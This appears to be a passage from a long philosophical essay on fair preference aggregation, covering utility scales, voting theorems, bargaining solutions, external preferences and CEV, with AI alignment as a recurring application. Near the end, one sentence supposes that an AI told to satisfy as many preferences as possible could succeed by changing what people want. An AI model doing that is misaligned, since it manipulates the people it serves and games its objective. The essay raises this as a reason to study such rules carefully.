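The grant is harder because the council could make several things equal. Equal money leads to the split, equal chances to a coin toss, equal ranges to music, and equal variances to drug research. Clara and Dev could both be as sincere as Yancy about treating people symmetrically and still want different projects to win.

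### Agreement under fair conditions

Rawls also based fairness on agreement, but on what people would agree to in suitable conditions. He imagined them choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their place in society or their own moral beliefs. Clara wouldn't know whether she loved orchestras, so she couldn't favour a principle because it helps people who do.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, applies this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that the main task is to find principles people can accept as fair while still disagreeing about morality, rather than to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. Even if someone found that theory, evidence and argument probably wouldn't convince everyone else, and a powerful AI that acted on it would be imposing it on them. Fair principles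 might come from ideas that many traditions already share, such as human rights, from what people would choose behind the veil, or from voting and public discussion.

Gabriel expects people behind the veil to agree that AI should be safe and shouldn't do things that benefit nobody. He suggests more tentatively that they would want opportunities for human control, and might want AI to give priority to the worst off. These principles don't help the council much with the grant. It could use them to rule out giving no grant, which Clara and Dev both like less than funding music. But to give priority to the worst off, it would need to compare Clara's and Dev's levels of well-being.

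A more basic objection is that whoever chooses the conditions has already made a judgment about what is fair. Harsanyi's observer, who has an equal chance of being anyone, picks the arrangement with the highest average utility. Rawls assumed that people don't know the probabilities, and argued that they would protect themselves against ending up in the worst position.

This difference can change the result. Suppose Clara's and Dev's numbers are comparable as they stand, and the only options are drug research and the split. Harsanyi's observer picks drug research because its average utility is 5, compared with 2 for the split. A more cautious chooser looks at the lowest utility under each option and picks the split, where it is 1, over drug research, where it is 0. (Rawls meant his principles for a society's basic institutions, not for single grants, so this only illustrates the two ways of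 choosing.) Whoever decides how much the veil should hide therefore helps decide whose preference prevails.

Gabriel's starting point, that people are free and equal, is also a moral position. Edgeworth, who thought some beings have a greater capacity for pleasure than others, might have asked in what respect people are equal. Voting doesn't avoid the problem, because people must first decide who votes and how to count the votes. Gabriel acknowledges that this could lead to a regress, much like the one Yancy complains of in the forest.

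Agreement on words can also hide disagreement about what they mean. Gabriel describes a review of 84 AI ethics documents that converged on five principles, including "justice and fairness", but differed on what the principles meant and how to apply them. Someone who wants AI to be fair may be thinking only of unbiased procedures, or also of who benefits.

Gabriel could reply that choosing conditions isn't taking Clara's or Dev's side. Both can accept, before they know which project the rule favours, that neither of them should be able to rig it. That seems right, and it makes some starting points much easier to defend than others. But conditions that nearly everyone accepts tend not to settle who gets the grant, and any strong enough to settle it are more open to dispute.

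### Rival conceptions on a par

Goodman suggests that there may be no best conception of fairness. He draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good.

Chang's example is a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, where only taste matters. Someone tries both and finds neither tastier. If the two were equally tasty, improving the pie with whipped cream would make it tastier than the sorbet. But the person may still find neither tastier, so the two weren't equal to begin with.

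Something similar could be true of the rules for the grant. A version of equal variance that handled duplicate options properly would be better than the present version, but this improvement wouldn't settle whether equal variance is fairer than equal ranges. If the two rules had been exactly equally fair before, the improvement should have made equal variance the fairer one.

Goodman's own example is hiring, and he cites a survey that lists more than twenty definitions of fairness for algorithms. An invented case shows how two of them conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a firm, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. The firm will shortlist 60 people, all of them qualified. "Equal opportunity" requires qualified men and qualified women to have the same chance, so the firm shortlists 40 men and 20 women. "Demographic parity" requires the firm to shortlist the same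 proportion of male and female applicants, so it shortlists 30 of each. Every qualified woman is then shortlisted, but only half of the qualified men are.

Goodman also cites a mathematical proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that three natural conditions for fairness generally can't all hold, even approximately. He concludes that some conceptions of fairness are on a par. When reasons don't settle a choice in this way, Chang thinks people can commit to an option, which gives them a new reason to choose it. According to Goodman, only people can make such a commitment, and an AI can then carry it out. He writes that delegating the choice to an AI is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable".

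This argument has gaps. Two conceptions of fairness can be incompatible even though one is better, at least for a particular purpose. People may also not know which is better. Chang's reply to that suggestion works for desserts because a person who has tasted both is the authority on how they taste to her, but nobody has the same authority over what is fair.

It is also unclear whose commitment should count. Chang describes an individual shaping her own life, but a council that commits to equal variance also decides what happens to Clara, who may have committed to equal ranges. The council's right to decide for her has to come from something other than its own commitment, such as an election. Gabriel makes a related argument that voting can make principles for AI legitimate because people have actively endorsed them.

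If Goodman is right, a program can't discover the correct rule for the grant by analysing more data, but it could still help the council choose a rule. Goodman argues that machine learning can't represent options on a par because it reduces everything to a single number. The developers could use that number to score how accurately the program predicts Clara's and Dev's preferences, rather than to rank conceptions of fairness. The program could then report which project each rescaling rule favours and leave the choice of rule to the council.

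Someone who wants the algorithm to choose the rule as well can reply that human councillors have no better reasons for choosing one rule over another. If the rules are on a par, whichever one a program picks is no worse than the others. Goodman also assumes that machines can't commit themselves to a conception of fairness, and does little to prove it. His case seems stronger if it rests on the idea that people should make the rules they live under. But residents could vote to let a program choose, and they could keep the power to change the rule later.

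The defender can add that an algorithm makes the choice of rule easier to see. Goodman warns against "drifting", or choosing an option without standing behind it. A council that decides each grant as it comes up can drift into favouring Clara's friends without stating a principle. If developers have to write down a definition, residents can read it and object. The council could also adopt the definition before anyone knows which grants will come up, so Clara can't claim someone chose it to defeat her.

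This protects people less if they can predict who will benefit. Equal ranges tend to favour people with preferences like Clara's, and equal variance tends to favour people like Dev. A developer who knew which of the two her own preferences resembled could choose the method that favours her, without knowing anything about the next grant.

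## Can a decision be fair without comparing strengths at all?

A council that distrusts every way of choosing a common scale could try to decide without one. Voting uses only the order in which each person ranks the options. Bargaining uses cardinal utilities, but it measures each person's gains against what that person would get if the talks failed, so nobody has to compare Clara's units with Dev's.

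### Voting on rankings

Clara ranks music first, then no grant, then the split, then drug research. Dev ranks drug research first, then the split, then music, then no grant. The Borda count combines such rankings by giving each option one point for every option a voter ranks below it.

| Option | Clara's points | Dev's points | Total | Total with "no grant" off the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund music | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
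| Fund drug research | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Split the money | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Fund neither | 2 | 0 | 2 | – |

Music wins without anyone having to say how strongly they feel. But it wins only because the list includes the option of giving no grant, which both people like less than music. Without that option, the other three tie.

Arrow's impossibility theorem, first published in 1950, implies that every rule based on rankings alone has some such defect. If there are at least three options and at least two people, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

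- Whatever rankings people have, the rule produces a collective ranking of all the options, without gaps or cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.

The proof is short for two people if neither is ever indifferent. If the council treated every disagreement between Clara and Dev as a tie, drug research would tie with both music and no grant. Music would then have to tie with no grant, but the council must rank music higher because both people prefer it. So the council must take somebody's side on at least one pair of options.

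Suppose the council sides with Dev and ranks drug research above music. It ranks music above no grant, so it must also rank drug research above no grant, and Dev gets his way on a second pair. By the third condition, he must get his way on that pair whenever he prefers drug research to no grant and Clara prefers the reverse, however they rank everything else. The rule must also handle other rankings, and repeating the step with those shows that Dev gets his way on every pair, which makes him a dictator. If the council had sided with Clara instead, she would be the dictator.

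Sen proved in 1970 that adding cardinal utilities, which record how strongly people feel, doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem if nobody can compare them between people. The third condition lets the council use only four numbers to rank music against drug research: Clara's 10 and 0, and Dev's 1 and 10. If the two scales aren't comparable, the result must stay the same when anyone rescales either of them. Clara's 10 and 0 could become 1,000 and 999, and Dev's 1 and 10 could become 0 and 1. The numbers then show only which option each person prefers, so Arrow's theorem applies again. Cardinal utilities add only the ratios between the gaps in one person's scores, and those ratios require a third option, which the third condition forbids the council to consider.

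Each solution gives up a different condition. The Borda count lets other options affect how two options rank against each other. Majority votes on each pair can produce cycles, like the one with the park, the pool and the library. A council that ranks one option above another only when everyone agrees avoids both problems but leaves some pairs unranked. For the grant, it could conclude only that music is better than nothing. Comparing utilities between people gives up Sen's requirement that rescaling one person's numbers doesn't change the result.

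A council could also hope that the options lie along a line and that everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction, because majority votes then can't produce cycles. Clara's and Dev's rankings both fit this pattern when the options are ordered from no grant to music, then the split, then drug research. Suppose a third resident, whose ranking also fits, likes the split best. The split then beats every other option by two votes to one, although Clara and Dev would both rather toss a coin between music and drug research. This happens because majority voting counts a faint preference as much as a passionate one. If the council finds that fair, it has decided that strength shouldn't count.

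### Gains over disagreement

The rules that rescale utilities avoid Sen's result by using other options to set the scale. The bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950 needs only one extra option, the disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. Leaving out any outcome that either person likes less than disagreement, it selects the one with the largest value of

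(v₁ − d₁)(v₂ − d₂),

where v₁ and v₂ are Clara's and Dev's utilities for the outcome and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities for disagreement.

Suppose someone doubles all of Dev's utilities and adds 5. The 5 disappears when we subtract d₂ from v₂, and the doubling makes each of his gains twice as large. Every product doubles, so the same outcome still has the largest product. The same reasoning works for any other rescaling of either person's utilities, which is why the Nash solution appeals to people who don't want to compare one person's utilities with another's.

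Nash also showed that his solution is the only one that meets four conditions. It must be efficient, treat the parties alike, and be unaffected by rescaling. The chosen outcome must also stay chosen if some of the unchosen outcomes become unavailable. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, quote an objection to this last condition from the economist William Thomson. He asked why the compromise shouldn't move against a party if most of the lost outcomes favoured that party.

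The solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 allows such a move. It first finds the largest gain each person could get without leaving the other worse off than if they failed to agree. It then gives both people the same fraction of their largest gain, and makes that fraction as big as possible. Rescaling doesn't change these fractions either.

### One grant and several disagreement points

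Suppose Clara and Dev bargain over lotteries between music and drug research, and let p be the chance of drug research. Clara's expected utility is 10 − 10p and Dev's is 1 + 9p.

If they get no grant when they disagree, Clara starts from 9 and Dev from 0, so their gains are 1 − 10p and 1 + 9p. The Nash solution maximizes the product of these gains, 1 − p − 90p², which is largest when p is 0, so music is funded outright. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Clara's is 1, when p is 0, and Dev's is 1.9, when p is 0.1 and Clara gains nothing. Setting (1 − 10p)/1 equal to (1 + 9p)/1.9 gives p = 0.032, so Dev has about a 3% chance of getting his research.

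If the city splits the money when they disagree, Clara starts from 1 and Dev from 3. Dev prefers the split to any lottery with p below 2/9, and Clara prefers it to any lottery with p above 9/10. Both solutions give the midpoint between these limits, 0.56.

If they disagree, the city could also pick one of them at random to decide. Clara would choose music and Dev would choose drug research, so each option would have an even chance. That lottery is worth 5 to her and 5.5 to him. No other lottery is better for both of them, so under both solutions they keep this one.

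| If they disagree | Clara's utility | Dev's utility | Chance of drug research (Nash) | Chance of drug research (Kalai–Smorodinsky) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 9 | 0 | 0% | 3% |
| The city splits the money | 1 | 3 | 56% | 56% |
| A random person decides | 5 | 5.5 | 50% | 50% |
| The city funds drug research | 0 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

The choice of disagreement point now decides who gets the grant, as the choice of weight did before. A council could even set the chance of drug research at any level it liked by making a lottery with that chance the disagreement point, since neither person could then gain without the other losing.

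The Nash solution also implies a relative weight. One more unit for Dev raises the product of their gains by the size of Clara's gain, and one more unit for Clara raises it by the size of Dev's. Near the solution, one of Dev's units therefore counts as much as w of Clara's, where w is Clara's gain divided by Dev's. When disagreement means no grant, each gains 1 from music, so w is 1, which is below the tie point of 10/9, and music wins. When disagreement means the split, Clara gains 3.39 and Dev 3.05. Their ratio is exactly 10/9, so the bargain can settle on a lottery. Doubling Dev's column would halve w and leave the result unchanged. The council sets the weight indirectly when it chooses the disagreement point.

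*Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) states that "any theory of compromise requires interpersonal utility comparisons". Its example is the dispute between Julius Caesar and his fellow consul Bibulus in 59 BC. Each consul's score for a policy is the share of the range of policies that he ranks no higher than that one, and a compromise is a policy that makes the lower of the two scores as high as possible. This method needs only rankings, but it treats equal shares as equal for both men. A council that uses such a score is comparing people by a standard it has chosen, whether or not it calls the result utility.

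An observer could sometimes work out the comparison from a council's decisions. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* studies councils that score each option by several sets of weights and judge it by the lowest total, as a council might if it shared Diamond's view that a coin toss can be fairer than either of its results. For instance, a council that cares only about the worse-off person switches from following Dev's preferences to following Clara's at the point where it considers them equally well off, so the switch shows how it lines up their scales. If a council simply adds up weighted utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, an observer can't separate the weights from the scales by looking at its decisions.

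Bargaining solutions are also a problem for anyone who wants collective choices to satisfy expected utility theory. Under that theory, a lottery can never be better than its best prize. But if the split is what happens when people disagree, Nash's rule ranks a lottery with a 56% chance of drug research and a 44% chance of music above either one for certain. Peitler and Schlag prove that no collective ranking that meets their rationality condition can agree with either the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

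### Is any disagreement point neutral?

Using no grant as the outcome of disagreement favors Clara, even though the city does nothing. She finds it nearly as good as music, so she can refuse almost any offer, while for Dev it is the worst option on the list. Private money can increase her advantage. If Clara would pay for a few concerts herself when the city funded nothing, her utility for disagreement might rise from 9 to 9.5. Dev's chance under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would then fall from about 3% to about 1%.

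Splitting a grant equally gives both people the same amount of money, but whoever proposes the split has already decided that equal money is the right starting point. Half a grant is worth much less to someone whose project needs the whole sum.

Choosing a random person has more advantages. It gives everyone the same chance and requires only their favourite options, so listing the laboratory twice makes no difference. If the city simply adopted that person's favourite, nobody could gain by lying, because an answer matters only if the city picks the person who gave it. But this method ignores second choices. Bargaining can correct this. Suppose someone proposes a festival that Clara and Dev both rate 8. Neither would choose it if picked, but it is better for both of them than the even lottery, and it is the Nash solution if that lottery is the disagreement point.

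The council still has to decide who is in the draw. If 60 of every 100 residents want music and 40 want drug research, Dev's side starts with a 40% chance when the council picks from all residents, but 50% when it picks between two organised groups. The council must also decide what the person drawn may choose. If one resident in 100 would close every hospital, the disagreement point includes a 1% chance of that, and the other 99 have a reason to offer this person something to prevent it. The council could forbid such choices, but it would then need a standard for deciding which ones.

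When software developers choose a rule for combining people's preferences, they can decide without noticing whether to compare the strength of those preferences. *FairFRESH* (2026), a system that recommends food for households, offers the Nash rule alongside one that maximises total utility and one that favours the worst-off member. The paper points out that the Nash optimum doesn't depend on how utilities compare across members, whereas rescaling one person's utilities can change the results of the other two rules. It sets the disagreement point at zero utility for each person, which in a household might reasonably mean getting no food.

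The same shortcut would make little sense for the grant, because zero means drug research on Clara's scale and no grant on Dev's, and these can't both happen. Multiplying the raw utilities anyway gives drug research a 44% chance. Adding 5 to all of Clara's numbers first would raise that chance to 69%, even though it changes none of her preferences.

### When bargaining ignores too much

Bargaining can make good use of how strongly each person feels about different issues, without anyone asking which person cares more. Suppose the city must also decide about the tram line, where Dev has 12 units at stake and Clara has none, and suppose Dev's utilities for the two decisions add up. If they disagree, one of them is chosen at random to decide both matters, and Clara would toss a coin about the tram. Under the Nash solution, Dev is certain to get his way on the tram, and in return the chance of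 drug research falls from one half to one third. Clara's expected utility rises from 5 to 6.67 and Dev's from 14.5 to 16.

It works less well when there is nothing to trade. In the earlier example, the nurse can either relieve Dev's severe pain, worth 200 units to him, or fetch Clara a slightly nicer ice cream, worth 0.1 to her. If the nurse does neither unless they agree, and q is the chance that she fetches the medicine, Dev's expected gain is 200q and Clara's is 0.1(1 − q). The product of these gains, 20q(1 − q), is largest when q is one half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is also one half. Both give Dev only a 50% chance of relief, and would do so even if the ice cream were worth a thousandth as much to Clara.

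This follows from ignoring rescaling. A rule that gives the same answer when someone divides all of Clara's utilities by a thousand can't treat her differently because she cares a thousand times less. A defender of the rule could answer that in real life Dev would offer Clara ice cream every day for a month, and she would gladly let the nurse fetch his medicine. That is a good answer when people have something to offer, but it doesn't help a patient who has no money or can't speak, and nearly everyone thinks the nurse should help that patient too.

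### What do people consider a good compromise?

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people prefer the Nash product or the sum. They recruited US adults through Mechanical Turk and screened them with a chart-reading test, which 646 of 3,239 people passed. Each participant in the main study imagined advising a local health department and chose the "best compromise" from three proposals affecting three equal-sized groups. The proposals cut waiting times, travel times or costs, or added years of life.

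In one example, the proposals cut the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours the second proposal, and the product favours the third. In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units. Where the two rules disagreed, 54% of responses from participants who saw only text matched the product and 17% matched the sum. Some participants also saw charts that showed the sum as an area or the product as a volume. Between 67% and 76% of their responses matched the product, and 11% to 18% matched the sum. Support for the product was strong even among people who saw only the area chart, which should have favoured the sum.

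The text-only result is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of these participants probably found the numbers hard to follow. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of text-only responses chose it, compared with 33% expected from random guessing.

A preference for the product also doesn't show that people think in terms of bargaining. Someone who wants to maximise total well-being could choose the third proposal because the first $50 off a bill helps a household more than the second $50. Moore and colleagues note that maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, which gives each additional gain less weight. They also tested a rule that adds up the benefits and subtracts a penalty for inequality. Participants preferred the product whenever the two rules disagreed, but at two settings of the penalty the rules agreed in every scenario tested.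 So we can't tell from the answers whether participants were thinking in terms of bargaining or had a moderate dislike of inequality.

The study provides even less evidence about how to compare Clara with Dev. Participants saw every group's benefits in the same unit, whether dollars, days, minutes or years, so they never had to decide how one group's units compared with another's. The researchers also set the disagreement point at one unit for every group. The results give a council some reason to expect that residents will dislike a decision that leaves one group with almost nothing. But they don't show where the bargaining should start, and a majority's intuitions about compromise could be mistaken or just reflect what people are used to.

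Moore and colleagues put the same questions to language models. When the two rules selected different proposals, a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced, chose the one selected by the product rule in 83% to 93% of its responses and never chose the one selected by the sum rule. But when both rules selected the same proposal, which should have been an easy case for a model using either rule, it chose that proposal only 40% to 65% of the time, depending on the instructions.

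Later experiments have varied the parties' bargaining positions. Le Pargneux and Cushman (2024), in *Moral Judgment is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, found that people making moral judgments favour the party who would do better without an agreement and hold the weaker party to stricter standards. *Hard bargains and even splits* reports that fairness judgments follow bargaining power in diverse cultures. But people don't all judge the same way. In *Modeling fairness judgments of splits between multiple parties*, 378 people chose how to divide resources among 2 to 18 others. Proportional shares best described the choices of about half, the Nash solution those of about 40%, and equal shares those of fewer than 10%.

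Whether people accept bargaining power as fair seems to depend on the situation. In *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions* (2025), Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman asked observers for the morally best way to split a fixed amount between two parties. When the parties were negotiating, or could trade with someone else, observers overwhelmingly favoured the one in the stronger position, and standard bargaining models predicted their answers precisely. When the money was a donation, observers instead favoured equality or the disadvantaged party.

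These results suggest that whether people think it fair for Clara to benefit from how little she minds getting no grant may depend on how the council awards the money. Public money for the arts or research looks more like a donation than a trade, so most people would probably object to her benefiting. But if the council announces that nobody gets anything until Clara and Dev agree, the two have to negotiate, and the same people might then consider her advantage fair.

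## Which preferences count in the choice between music and drug research?

Suppose the council somehow learned that one of Dev's units is worth one of Clara's. The relative weight w would be 1, and music would beat drug research by 11 to 10. The council could still doubt whether these were the right numbers to add. Clara gives music 10, no grant 9 and drug research 0, so nine of her ten points come from not wanting the city to fund the research, and only one from wanting music. Dev's numbers reflect what he values now, and the drugs might change that. His numbers also come from his choices, and people don't always enjoy what they choose.

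### Should Clara's objection count?

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin called a preference personal if it is about what the person herself does or gets, and external if it is about what others do or get. Clara's wish to hear an orchestra is personal. Her wish that nobody get public money to study mind-altering drugs is external, since she would take no part in the research. A summary by BLTC Research gives a simpler example, in which a man's wish to be rich should count but his wish that someone else be poor should not.

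Dworkin argued that counting external preferences gives some people more than an equal share of influence. He imagined a community choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose ten residents want to swim, ten want to see plays, and five who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the community counts only personal preferences, the two sides tie at ten each. If it also counts the five admirers, the pool wins 15 to 10, though still only ten people want to swim. Dworkin called this double counting, because each swimmer benefits from his own preference and again from the preferences of people who wish him well.

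The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that this counts nobody twice. The five admirers have one preference each, just as the swimmers do, and leaving those preferences out means not counting them at all. Hart seems right about the arithmetic, but Dworkin later gave an argument that doesn't depend on double counting. If a Nazi wants the preferences of Jews to count for less than other people's, a procedure that gives everyone's preferences equal weight would undermine itself by giving weight to that one. This argument covers fewer cases, though. It doesn't apply to Clara, because she objects to the research itself and doesn't think Dev should count for less than she does.

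Harsanyi excluded some preferences for a different reason. He argued in 1977 that utilitarians help others out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't require us to help him hurt another. He therefore left out preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He later favoured excluding all external preferences, even kind ones, because counting them would give people with many well-wishers an unfair advantage.

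However, many external preferences are sincere moral views. A white abolitionist in 1850s Boston had no personal stake in slavery, so a count of only personal preferences would have excluded his opposition to it. It would still have included slave owners' wish to keep their unpaid workers, because that wish was about what they themselves would get.

A defender of the exclusion can answer that the abolitionist was giving a reason, and that reasons don't belong in the sum. Slavery was wrong because of what it did to enslaved people, and it would have been just as wrong if nobody in Boston had minded. Similarly, if the drug research would harm volunteers, the council should count that harm, not how strongly Clara feels about it. Harsanyi's 1955 paper also supports the exclusion. It distinguishes a person's own preferences from her ethical preferences, which are the ones she has when she considers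 everyone impartially. The council is trying to reach an impartial ranking, so if it adds in Clara's moral view, it treats one person's conclusion as part of the evidence.

This is a good answer, but somebody still has to judge whether the research is wrong, and in a democracy that is partly up to people like Clara. A council that leaves her objection out of the sum should still let her argue and vote against the research.

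The council would have to treat Dev the same way. If he wants the research mainly because it might help strangers with depression, his preference is largely about what other people get. Suppose eight of his ten points for drug research come from that hope. If the council removes those eight points and Clara's objection, music and drug research tie at 2 each. The council would need to know Clara's and Dev's motives, and each could gain by describing a hope for others as a hope for themselves.

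External preferences create a further difficulty because they can affect how people feel. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) discusses personal preferences based on external ones as a separate category. Clara, for example, may want to avoid the distress she would feel if the city funded the research. The distress would be hers, although she would feel it only because of what other people were doing.

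Ng would count Clara's distress. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* separates two ways of caring about others. Someone may be happier because other people are happy (the minding effect), or may care about their welfare apart from any effect on her own feelings (the concerning effect). Ng argues that a social decision should include the minding effect and leave out the concerning effect, because the total already includes the other people's welfare. He applies the same rule to malice. If the units in the table also measured happiness, music would win at w = 1 only if more than eight of Clara's nine points came from her own distress.

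The Williams Committee, a British committee on obscenity, rejected distress of this kind as a ground for coercion. In a passage Dworkin quotes in *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, the committee warned that allowing people to be coerced because the thought of their actions upset others would deny "any substantive individual liberty at all". That is a strong argument against banning Dev from taking drugs at home. It is weaker against Clara's position on the grant, because a city that declines to fund research doesn't coerce anyone.

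### Removing the objection

If the council removes Clara's objection, drug research is no worse for her than no grant, so both score 0. Music is one point better than no grant, so it scores 1. The split would pay for half as much music, so it scores 0.5. Dev's scores stay the same.

| Option | Clara, without her objection | Dev | Total at w = 1 | Total under equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
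| Fund music | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Fund drug research | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2.56 |
| Split the money | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.97 |
| Fund neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At w = 1, drug research now wins by 10 to 2, where music had won by 11 to 10. The tie point has dropped from 10/9 to 1/9, so music wins only if one of Dev's units is worth less than a ninth of one of Clara's. A shift toward drug research is to be expected, because Clara's main reason for opposing it has been removed.

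The result under the equal-variance rule, which divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, changes in the opposite direction. The rule favoured drug research by 2.56 to 2.46 when it included Clara's objection. The council has now excluded that objection, which was nine-tenths of her case against the research, yet the rule favours music by 2.67 to 2.56.

This happens because the rule magnifies whatever differences remain in Clara's scores. Removing the objection divides the gap between her scores for music and drug research by 10, from 10 to 1, but divides her standard deviation by about 11, from 4.53 to 0.41. Her gap on the common scale therefore grows from 2.21 to 2.41, overtaking Dev's 2.30. Under equal ranges, the totals are the same as before, at 1.1 for music and 1.0 for drug research. Five of the six rescaling rules now favour music, up from two when Clara's objection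 counted.

The council could avoid this by setting the weight before removing any preferences. Equalizing variance gave a weight of 1.16 with Clara's full preferences. If the council keeps that weight and then drops her objection, music scores 2.16 and drug research 11.6.

The right order depends on what the common scale is for. If it is meant to show how much people care, the council should set the weight first, because ignoring part of what Clara wants doesn't make her care more about the rest. If it is meant to give everyone an equal say over their own lives, there is a case for removing the objection first, because otherwise someone whose strongest preferences the council excluded would have very little say left. A programmer could easily choose either order without noticing that it decides who gets the grant.

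### People who want others to suffer

Clara doesn't want to harm Dev, but some people want to harm others. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic games in which players accept a loss to make someone else worse off. An AI that acted for a whole population would have to deal with such preferences.

Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* examines what could happen in a bargaining procedure. CEV, or "coherent extrapolated volition", is Yudkowsky's idea that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. In the version Cederborg examines, each person's delegate negotiates and votes on what the AI will do. The delegates must act as if a random draw among the votes will decide the outcome.

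In Cederborg's thought experiment, a few fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment the AI can devise. If the others refuse to negotiate, the fanatics' delegates will vote for that punishment, and the others must act as if it has a small chance of winning. The fanatics would accept a milder punishment if it were nearly certain. The others prefer the milder punishment to the risk of the worst one, so nearly everyone votes for it. The milder punishment can still be horrifying, as long as the AI could think of something much worse.

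In the discussion under Cederborg's post, a commenter quotes a note in which Yudkowsky accepts the criticism and gives a numerical example. Suppose one person in 100 would create a hell for everyone else, and the other 99 would create a heaven for all. Suppose also that, compared with nothing, hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If people can't agree and a random person decides, an ordinary person's expected utility is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. A future worth nothing to that person would be slightly better, so the hostile 1% can demand everything in return for agreeing. If hell were 1,000 times as bad, the expected utility would be −9.01, and ordinary people would accept a fairly bad hell to avoid the random choice. Yudkowsky concludes that this is enough reason not to use a random dictator as the disagreement point.

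An AI that added up normalised utilities would have no disagreement point for fanatics to exploit, but it could still do what they want. Suppose it faces four yes-or-no questions, one of which is whether to hurt a man called Steve, and it divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation across all 16 combinations of answers. Steve has one unit at stake in each question, so his standard deviation is 1. Bob has one unit at stake in seeing Steve hurt and doesn't care about the other three questions, so his is 0.5. After rescaling, hurting Steve is worth 2 to Bob and avoiding it is worth 1 to Steve, so the AI hurts Steve if nobody else cares either way.

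Steve can't outweigh Bob's wish by caring more about his own safety. If his safety mattered ten times as much to him as each of the other questions, it would be worth 1.97 on the common scale, compared with 2 for Bob's wish. It would stay below 2 as long as Steve cared about anything else. Equalizing ranges instead of variance has the same effect, giving Steve's safety 0.77 and Bob's wish 1. Equal variance was meant to give everyone an equal say, but Bob can use all of his against Steve, while Steve has to divide his among everything he cares about.

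Cederborg thinks such cases all arise because the AI adopts preferences about Steve without giving him meaningful control over which ones. He suggests that the bargaining procedure should count a preference about Steve only if it shows concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. This would exclude Bob's wish and the fanatics' wish for punishment.

Some readers doubted that the problem would arise in practice. One expected true fanatics to be rare and thought that people who advocate eternal torture are confused and would change their minds on reflection. Cederborg answers that excluding religious fanatics would not be enough, because the procedure would still give the most influence to the remaining people who were most determined to hurt others. Another reader argued that a well-designed procedure should never let people gain by threatening harm. Such a rule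 would deal with people who were bluffing, but the fanatics in the thought experiment want the punishment for its own sake.

Cederborg's rule is a reasonable way to deal with Bob, but it is harder to apply to Clara. If Dev planned to volunteer for the trial and Clara objected because she was afraid for him, the rule would count her objection as concern for his well-being, even though Dev might resent it. If she simply despised people who take drugs, the rule would exclude her objection unless Dev approved of it. The fanatics might also learn to say that punishment is good for a heretic's soul, and the AI would then need its own view of well-being to tell whether they were right.

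### Which Dev should the council listen to?

Suppose Dev plans to take part in the research, and the drug changes what he values. After the trial, he cares much less about exploring the mind, and music moves him more than it ever did. He would then give music 7 and drug research 2, instead of 1 and 10. If we leave out Clara's objection and keep w at 1, drug research wins by 10 to 2 using Dev's present preferences, but music wins by 8 to 2 using his later ones.

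The later Dev exists only if the city funds the research, however. If the council chooses music because the later Dev would prefer it, Dev never takes the drug. He keeps his present preferences and gets an option that he rates at 1. (The figures also assume that a unit means the same to Dev before and after the trial, which is a comparison much like the one between Dev and Clara.)

Counting later preferences would cause another problem if the drug instead made Dev love the research even more, because the rule would then favour outcomes that make people want them. An AI told to satisfy as many preferences as possible could succeed by changing what people want, without improving anything else about their lives.

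Harsanyi counted only the preferences a person has now. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he measures how well off someone is by how far his life, including what he can reasonably expect of the future, satisfies his present informed preferences. These are the preferences he would have now with full information. Harsanyi's example is Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for a useless drug because he thinks it is the best one. Ron's informed preference is for the drug that works. Harsanyi points out that using only present preferences avoids the difficulties the philosopher Richard Brandt raised about desires that change over time.

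The American philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't have all the relevant information when making some choices. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she describes experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and also change what they care about most. Her best-known example is becoming a vampire. Every vampire may be delighted with the change, but a human can't know what being a vampire is like, and anyone who became one would judge the result by a vampire's values. Her main real-life example is having a first child.

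If the drug is like this, Harsanyi's test doesn't give a clear answer for Dev. Ron can learn from his doctor which medicine works and still have the same wish to recover. Dev can get the missing information only by taking the drug, which may change what he values. "What Dev would want if he knew" could mean what the changed Dev wants, or what the present Dev would want if he could have the knowledge without the change. Harsanyi probably needs the second meaning, but no experiment could reveal what Dev would want in that case.

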